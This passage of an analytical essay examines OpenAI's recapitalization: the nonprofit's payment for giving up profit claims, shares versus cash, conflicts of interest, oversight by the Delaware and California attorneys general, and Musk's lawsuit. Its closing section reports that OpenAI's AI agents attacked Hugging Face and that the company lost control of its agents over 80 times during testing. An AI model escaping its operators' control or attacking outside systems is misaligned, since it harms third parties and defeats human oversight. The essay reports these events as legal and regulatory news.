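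But the interview's figures were also meant to include payment for control, which the nonprofit kept in a looser form. It mainly gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. The table compares that claim with a 26 per cent stake, ignoring delay, later share issues and the yearly rise in Microsoft's cap.

| OpenAI's total profits | Old claim, $200 billion threshold | Old claim, $1 trillion threshold | 26 per cent stake |
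|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $300 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.8 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The old claim pays more once total profits exceed about $270 billion with the lower threshold, or about $1.35 trillion with the higher one. So the nonprofit got safer money but gave up most of the reward in the cases that Wiblin thought accounted for most of its claim's value. Whether this was a good exchange depends on the true threshold and on whether investors would have funded that much growth with the caps still in place.

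The nonprofit did get some of the reward back through a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI says only that the extra equity would be "significant". At the end of 2025, the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times in December 2026 and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. The stake has probably gained value since then, because OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*. However, new share issues may have reduced the nonprofit's percentage.

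Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from 32.5 per cent to 27 per cent in the recapitalization. In return, it was freed from the cap on its profits and gained rights to technology developed after AGI, Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reported. Some of Microsoft's IP rights end in 2032, according to Glenn Lockwood's summary of the new terms. Its rights to confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if a panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI. The two companies revised the terms again in 2026, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and reportedly limiting OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to $38 billion.

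Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft now held more of the for-profit than the nonprofit did, and said this was because his company had taken a risk. That is a fair reason for a large return but a weaker one for the rights after AGI, since Microsoft had made its early investments on the understanding that it wouldn't get those rights.

People disagree about whether anyone independent checked the price. In 2024 Chan Loui knew the nonprofit had its own lawyers but not whether it had its own valuers. The banks she and Wiblin could name seemed to be working for OpenAI as a whole and for Microsoft. Delaware's attorney general later hired a financial adviser, which counts in the deal's favour. But in its public account of the stake, OpenAI gives the size and market value without showing how anyone priced the profits above the caps, so outsiders can't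 check the most important part of the valuation.

### Shares and cash

Wiblin thought the form of payment could matter almost as much as the amount, and that hardly anyone was talking about it. Shareholders in a private company often can't sell until it lists on a stock exchange, or can sell only slowly. A nonprofit with only such shares would be rich on paper but unable to make grants. He argued that money for AI safety and governance would do the most good before AGI arrived, and that by the time OpenAI was a mature public company there would be little left to influence. He thought it would be almost negligent for the nonprofit to take only shares and lock them up for decades.

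Chan Loui compared this to being promised an inheritance and "waiting for the other person to die". She wanted the nonprofit to receive a mix of cash and shares, some with voting rights, and suggested that the for-profit might have to pay out some cash every year. She doubted that the nonprofit could be paid mostly in cash, because OpenAI was always raising money and never had much to spare.

Wiblin proposed letting the nonprofit sell about 10 per cent of its shares each year. He meant this as a compromise, since people who expected AGI by 2028 would want to spend nearly everything at once. If the shares were worth $37.5 billion, the sales would raise $3.75 billion in the first year, roughly what he thought grantmakers in the field could use. If they were worth the $140.2 billion in last year's filing, the sales would raise $14 billion, which is probably too much to spend well by his own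 account of the field.

One reason to keep the shares is that the nonprofit can give more as the company grows, a point OpenAI has made, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. A nonprofit that had sold heavily in 2024 would have missed the tripling in value that followed. But nearly all of its wealth now depends on one company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity* (2026) appeared alongside news that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below internal projections. The nonprofit could sell ordinary shares without losing its right to appoint directors, which comes from its Class N shares, but it would have fewer votes to stop other shareholders from removing those directors.

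In 2025 Wiblin's worry looked justified. The nonprofit began the year with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants, or 0.03 per cent of its equity's year-end value. The recipients worked on causes such as job training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). These are good causes, but very different from the safety and governance work he had in mind.

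Giving has since risen sharply. In December 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, that the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. It has therefore had cash to spend, but the $1 billion is less than 1 per cent of its assets. The law sets no minimum payout for the nonprofit because, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, it still qualifies as a public charity. A private foundation would generally have to pay out about 5 per cent of its investment assets a year, which on $140.2 billion would be $7 billion.

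## Who could protect the nonprofit's interests

The nonprofit would get a fair price for giving up control only if someone insisted on it. The seller does that in an ordinary sale, but here the nonprofit's board included the chief executive of the business that would be released from its control.

### A sale at arm's length

Wiblin understood that the law required an arm's-length transaction, in which the two sides negotiate as if they were unrelated, each for its own benefit. Chan Loui agreed and said this was how the parties were supposed to arrive at fair market value. A negotiated price is decent evidence of what something is worth when the buyer wants to pay little and the seller wants to receive a lot, but it is poor evidence when the same people are on both sides.

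Altman stood on both sides of the deal, and Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that his conflict had got worse because he now wanted equity in the business. Before that, he could at least say that he didn't profit from it directly. Employees with equity had the same conflict, since any dollar the nonprofit failed to get would stay with them and the investors. Wiblin thought that the investors' right to take back $6.6 billion amounted to holding the business hostage. Buyers often set deadlines, so the refund right did not by itself rule out an arm's-length deal. But unlike an ordinary seller, the nonprofit could not let the deadline pass without damaging the business through which it pursued its purpose.

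Chan Loui thought Altman could present his case to the nonprofit's board but would have to stay out of its discussion and vote. A majority of the directors without a conflict of interest would then have to approve the deal, though she said she would need to check the bylaws. Wiblin wanted stricter rules, under which Altman could not even propose the deal, the lawyers and bankers who set the price would owe their duty to the nonprofit alone, and someone would examine the other directors' financial and personal ties. The nonprofit had its own lawyers, but nobody had announced a valuation adviser.

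Wiblin's version is closer to what "arm's length" means, but it is hard to imagine in practice, because a nonprofit with two employees could not have prepared a transaction of this size without the business's staff.

Both of them put their hopes in the directors who had joined since the 2023 crisis. Chan Loui said people had assumed these directors were friendlier to Altman, but she hoped they would still use independent judgement and believed they had no conflict of interest. That is harder to say of the 2026 board. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that most directors of the nonprofit and the PBC had business ties that could affect their judgement, such as running a company that is a large OpenAI customer. OpenAI has promised California that most of the PBC's directors will be independent, but the PBC's board decides for itself who counts as independent.

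When Wiblin asked what she would tell the directors, Chan Loui said they should remember their fiduciary duties and work out what was best for the nonprofit and its purpose, whatever the public or the investors might want. She said that although they would be giving up something irreplaceable, they should still make sure the nonprofit received enough for it. They would also have to decide how the nonprofit could best serve the community afterwards, which she didn't know herself. This is sensible advice, but nobody inside OpenAI could make the directors follow it.

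### Two attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, so American states leave that job mainly to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. OpenAI's nonprofit answered to two attorneys general: Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it was incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it had its headquarters and most of its assets. Chan Loui said Delaware oversaw governance and California the assets.

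Either state's attorney general could have objected that the plan was contrary to the nonprofit's purpose, even if the nonprofit got a good price. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's powers come from a statute on the supervision of charities, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites. The statute covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and makes the attorney general responsible for their compliance with their founding documents as well as for their assets.

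Wiblin suggested that the federal tax authorities had an interest too. Chan Loui expected little from them, because the business had probably never made a profit and the government had therefore lost little or no tax. OpenAI had made its promises to the public and to the two states, and she thought the states would act on them. She found Delaware's involvement interesting because the state is known as a hands-off regulator.

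She also wondered whether the two states might want different things, since California would like OpenAI to stay and pay tax there. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) supports her guess, listing OpenAI's commitment to remain in California alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. The first term of Bonta's agreement with OpenAI concerns the location of its headquarters. There is no evidence that he gave up any protection for the charity in exchange, but California's wish to keep OpenAI gives the state a reason not to press the company too hard.

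### Notice and approval

Chan Loui told Wiblin that California had to approve the plan, "because you're required to give notice" of a conversion or of a transaction involving a large part of a charity's assets. Wiblin was pleased to hear that the state had to "affirmatively support it". But a duty to give notice doesn't imply a duty to get approval. Notice gives the regulator time to object, but the deal can go ahead without the regulator's agreement unless approval is also required.

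California's Corporations Code requires the attorney general's written approval when a California charity with assets becomes an ordinary company, and Chan Loui may have had this rule in mind. But OpenAI, Inc. was a Delaware charity, and it planned to remain a charity while giving up control of a business.

The states eventually acted as though OpenAI only had to notify them, and neither formally approved the recapitalization. OpenAI notified California on 10 and 13 October 2025. On 27 October it signed the memorandum with the state's attorney general, who agreed that he "shall not object" if certain conditions held. Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection".

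If OpenAI had needed approval, California could have stopped the plan by doing nothing, and OpenAI would have had to sue. Without an approval requirement, an attorney general who dislikes a deal has to sue to stop it, which is expensive and uncertain. This difference probably mattered less for OpenAI than for most charities, because a lawsuit by either state might have outlasted the investors' deadline. Even the threat of one gave the attorneys general something close to a veto.

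### The review

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, seven weeks before the interview came out. California may have started earlier, because Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reports that Delaware confirmed its inquiry in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit. Chan Loui knew in November 2024 that Delaware had sent OpenAI a list of questions and that OpenAI was talking to California. She found this encouraging, since she and her co-authors had ended their article earlier that year hoping someone would look into the matter.

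Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction, so it got some of the independent financial scrutiny that Chan Loui had wanted on the nonprofit's behalf. But a banker working for the nonprofit would try to get the highest price, whereas a regulator's adviser assesses whether a proposed deal is fair. Because OpenAI is so hard to value, a wide range of prices could pass as fair. Delaware's announcement gives no valuation from Moelis.

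The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control because of "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

Under California's agreement, Attorney General Bonta relied "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI and its advisers had told him, including that the recapitalization was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. The clause also protects the state, because Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material fact, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI misled him, it can't hold him to the promise, though this helps only if someone finds out.

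The California Attorney General also obtained continuing duties from OpenAI:

- The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice does not start the clock.
- The attorney general can hire experts to review such a transaction and charge the nonprofit for them.
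- Members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC every quarter. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations.

Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance, but again, the notice doesn't give it a right to forbid them. If OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, California would have three weeks to decide whether to go to court.

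Not For Private Gain reported that by September 2026 there was no public sign of any event that required notice. It assumed that the meetings were taking place, although nobody had published anything about them. It also found evidence that the safety committee had used its powers. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information.

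The same review found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the business, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI, but Taylor gave this description himself, under oath. The nonprofit he described resembles the ordinary corporate foundation that Chan Loui had feared it would become if it lost control. If its chair sees it this way even though it has kept control, more of the oversight falls to the attorneys general.

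### Who else could sue

Wiblin listed the people who would have a grievance if the business left the nonprofit without paying it properly. Taxpayers and the public had been promised that the charity's assets would serve its mission. Scientists had joined because of that mission and might have worked elsewhere if OpenAI had been an ordinary company. Donors had given money to a charity. He thought OpenAI might also have hired more foreign staff early on because nonprofits were exempt from a cap on work visas, though he still meant to check this.

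Hardly any of these people could have taken OpenAI to court. Being one of a charity's many intended beneficiaries is generally not enough to give someone standing, the right to bring a particular claim. This is why the coalition described in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* did not sue and instead petitioned Bonta to use his authority. One member spoke of over $300 billion in nonprofit assets.

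Chan Loui named two possible exceptions: a donor such as Musk, who alleged that OpenAI had misrepresented itself to him, and a group with a special interest in the charity but no direct financial stake. She said an attorney general who did not want to litigate could appoint a group such as an AI research organisation to sue on the state's behalf, though this would be rare. She gave the example of a Hawaii case in which neighbours went to court to keep a food concession off land held in trust.

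Her description fits *Kapiolani Park Preservation Society v. City and County of Honolulu* (1988), though she didn't name the case. The city, which held the park as trustee, planned to lease part of it for a restaurant, and Hawaii's attorney general sided with the city. The state's supreme court let the society sue because otherwise nobody could have challenged the city.

The court gave the neighbours standing, against the attorney general's wishes. Chan Loui had treated two separate routes as one. An attorney general can authorise an outsider, known as a relator, to sue in the state's name. Separately, a court can allow a group with a special interest to sue in its own name. In a follow-up episode with Wiblin in March 2025, she described the second route and said a court might turn to a special-interest party if the attorneys general stayed silent.

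The Hawaiian case would probably not help OpenAI's critics much. The court made its exception because the attorney general had actively supported the alleged breach of trust. Bonta and Jennings negotiated with OpenAI for months and won concessions, so a judge would be reluctant to conclude that they had abandoned the public.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California in August 2024. The claim most relevant here was breach of charitable trust. Musk alleged that he had given money for a stated charitable use and that OpenAI had turned it to another. A donor who makes an outright gift usually has no more right to sue than anyone else, so Musk had to show that his gifts came with binding conditions. Wiblin recalled that Musk had given or committed about $100 million, more than twice the cash OpenAI counted from him.

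Musk also made California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a party to the case. According to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him, arguing that the federal court had no jurisdiction over him and that Musk had no valid claim against him.

On 4 March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion before a trial, but offered to hold the trial early. She thought it was a close question whether Musk's dealings with OpenAI had created a charitable trust. If they had, she saw nothing unfair in an order preserving OpenAI's corporate form, because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves.

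Chan Loui suspected the judge was also signalling to the attorneys general that they should act. After the order, the nonprofit's directors could later face a claim that they had breached their duty if they went ahead. Two months later, OpenAI abandoned the plan to end nonprofit control. The order may have contributed, although OpenAI did not give it as a reason.

The three-week trial took place in the spring of 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*, he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. In effect, the jury found that the three-year period had begun before August 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and said there was "a substantial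 amount of evidence" for it, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

The jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that they also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival.

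Each side claimed more than this. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was "substantive" and not technical, because Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. That may be a fair account of Musk's timing, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI kept to its purpose. Musk said the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", but the jury had not found that they did.

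Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested the appeal would be hard to win. Appeals courts usually defer to juries on questions of fact, such as when a claim first arose. Even if Musk wins, the appeal would at first address only the deadline for suing.

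### More money or a different structure

In November 2024 Chan Loui predicted that any court challenge would "come down to compensation". If a court found the deal unfair, she expected it to redo the valuation and order a larger payment. She couldn't see a judge telling OpenAI to keep its structure, because in her view the directors were in a hard position and had not clearly breached their duty. Wiblin agreed, and said a court would have to believe it understood the nonprofit's mission better than the board did to do that.

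No court has tested Chan Loui's prediction. Musk asked for hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, but he lost before the court considered a remedy. The March 2025 order counts against her prediction, since the judge was at least willing to consider preserving OpenAI's structure.

Chan Loui was right that the dispute would probably end in a negotiated settlement, because good lawyers would try to settle with the attorneys general first. The settlement was more about governance than money. The states insisted that the nonprofit keep control and that safety decisions follow the mission alone, but the nonprofit's share of the business came out near the low end of the range she had heard. Her reasoning about judges may be sound, but it doesn't carry over to attorneys general, who can refuse to settle without a particular structure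 even though a judge would have to find a breach of duty before imposing it.

### The state actions of 2026

Both attorneys general scrutinized OpenAI again in the autumn of 2026, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The Delaware Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, as Baker reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). A subpoena is a legal demand for information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. This one is not yet a case under charity law, but it could lead to one because Delaware Attorney General Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries and made safety commitments a condition of her non-objection.

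California went further. Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served his own subpoena, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November he sued in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without enough supervision. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

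The complaint rests on California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and on a Civil Code provision that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. Neither is charity law, so Bonta could have brought the same claims against an AI company that had never had a nonprofit parent.

He had a possible charity-law argument, because the PBC's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain had already called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with that duty. But to prove a breach, he would probably need evidence of what the directors knew and how they decided. He could more easily show that OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading, or that its testing endangered other people's computers.

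Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of other incidents and answering his subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. If this is true, California has not got what it needed from the regular meetings and timely information that OpenAI promised in 2025.

The nonprofit is a defendant, along with the PBC. Bonta is responsible for protecting the nonprofit's charitable assets, and he is asking a court for civil penalties that could come partly from those assets.
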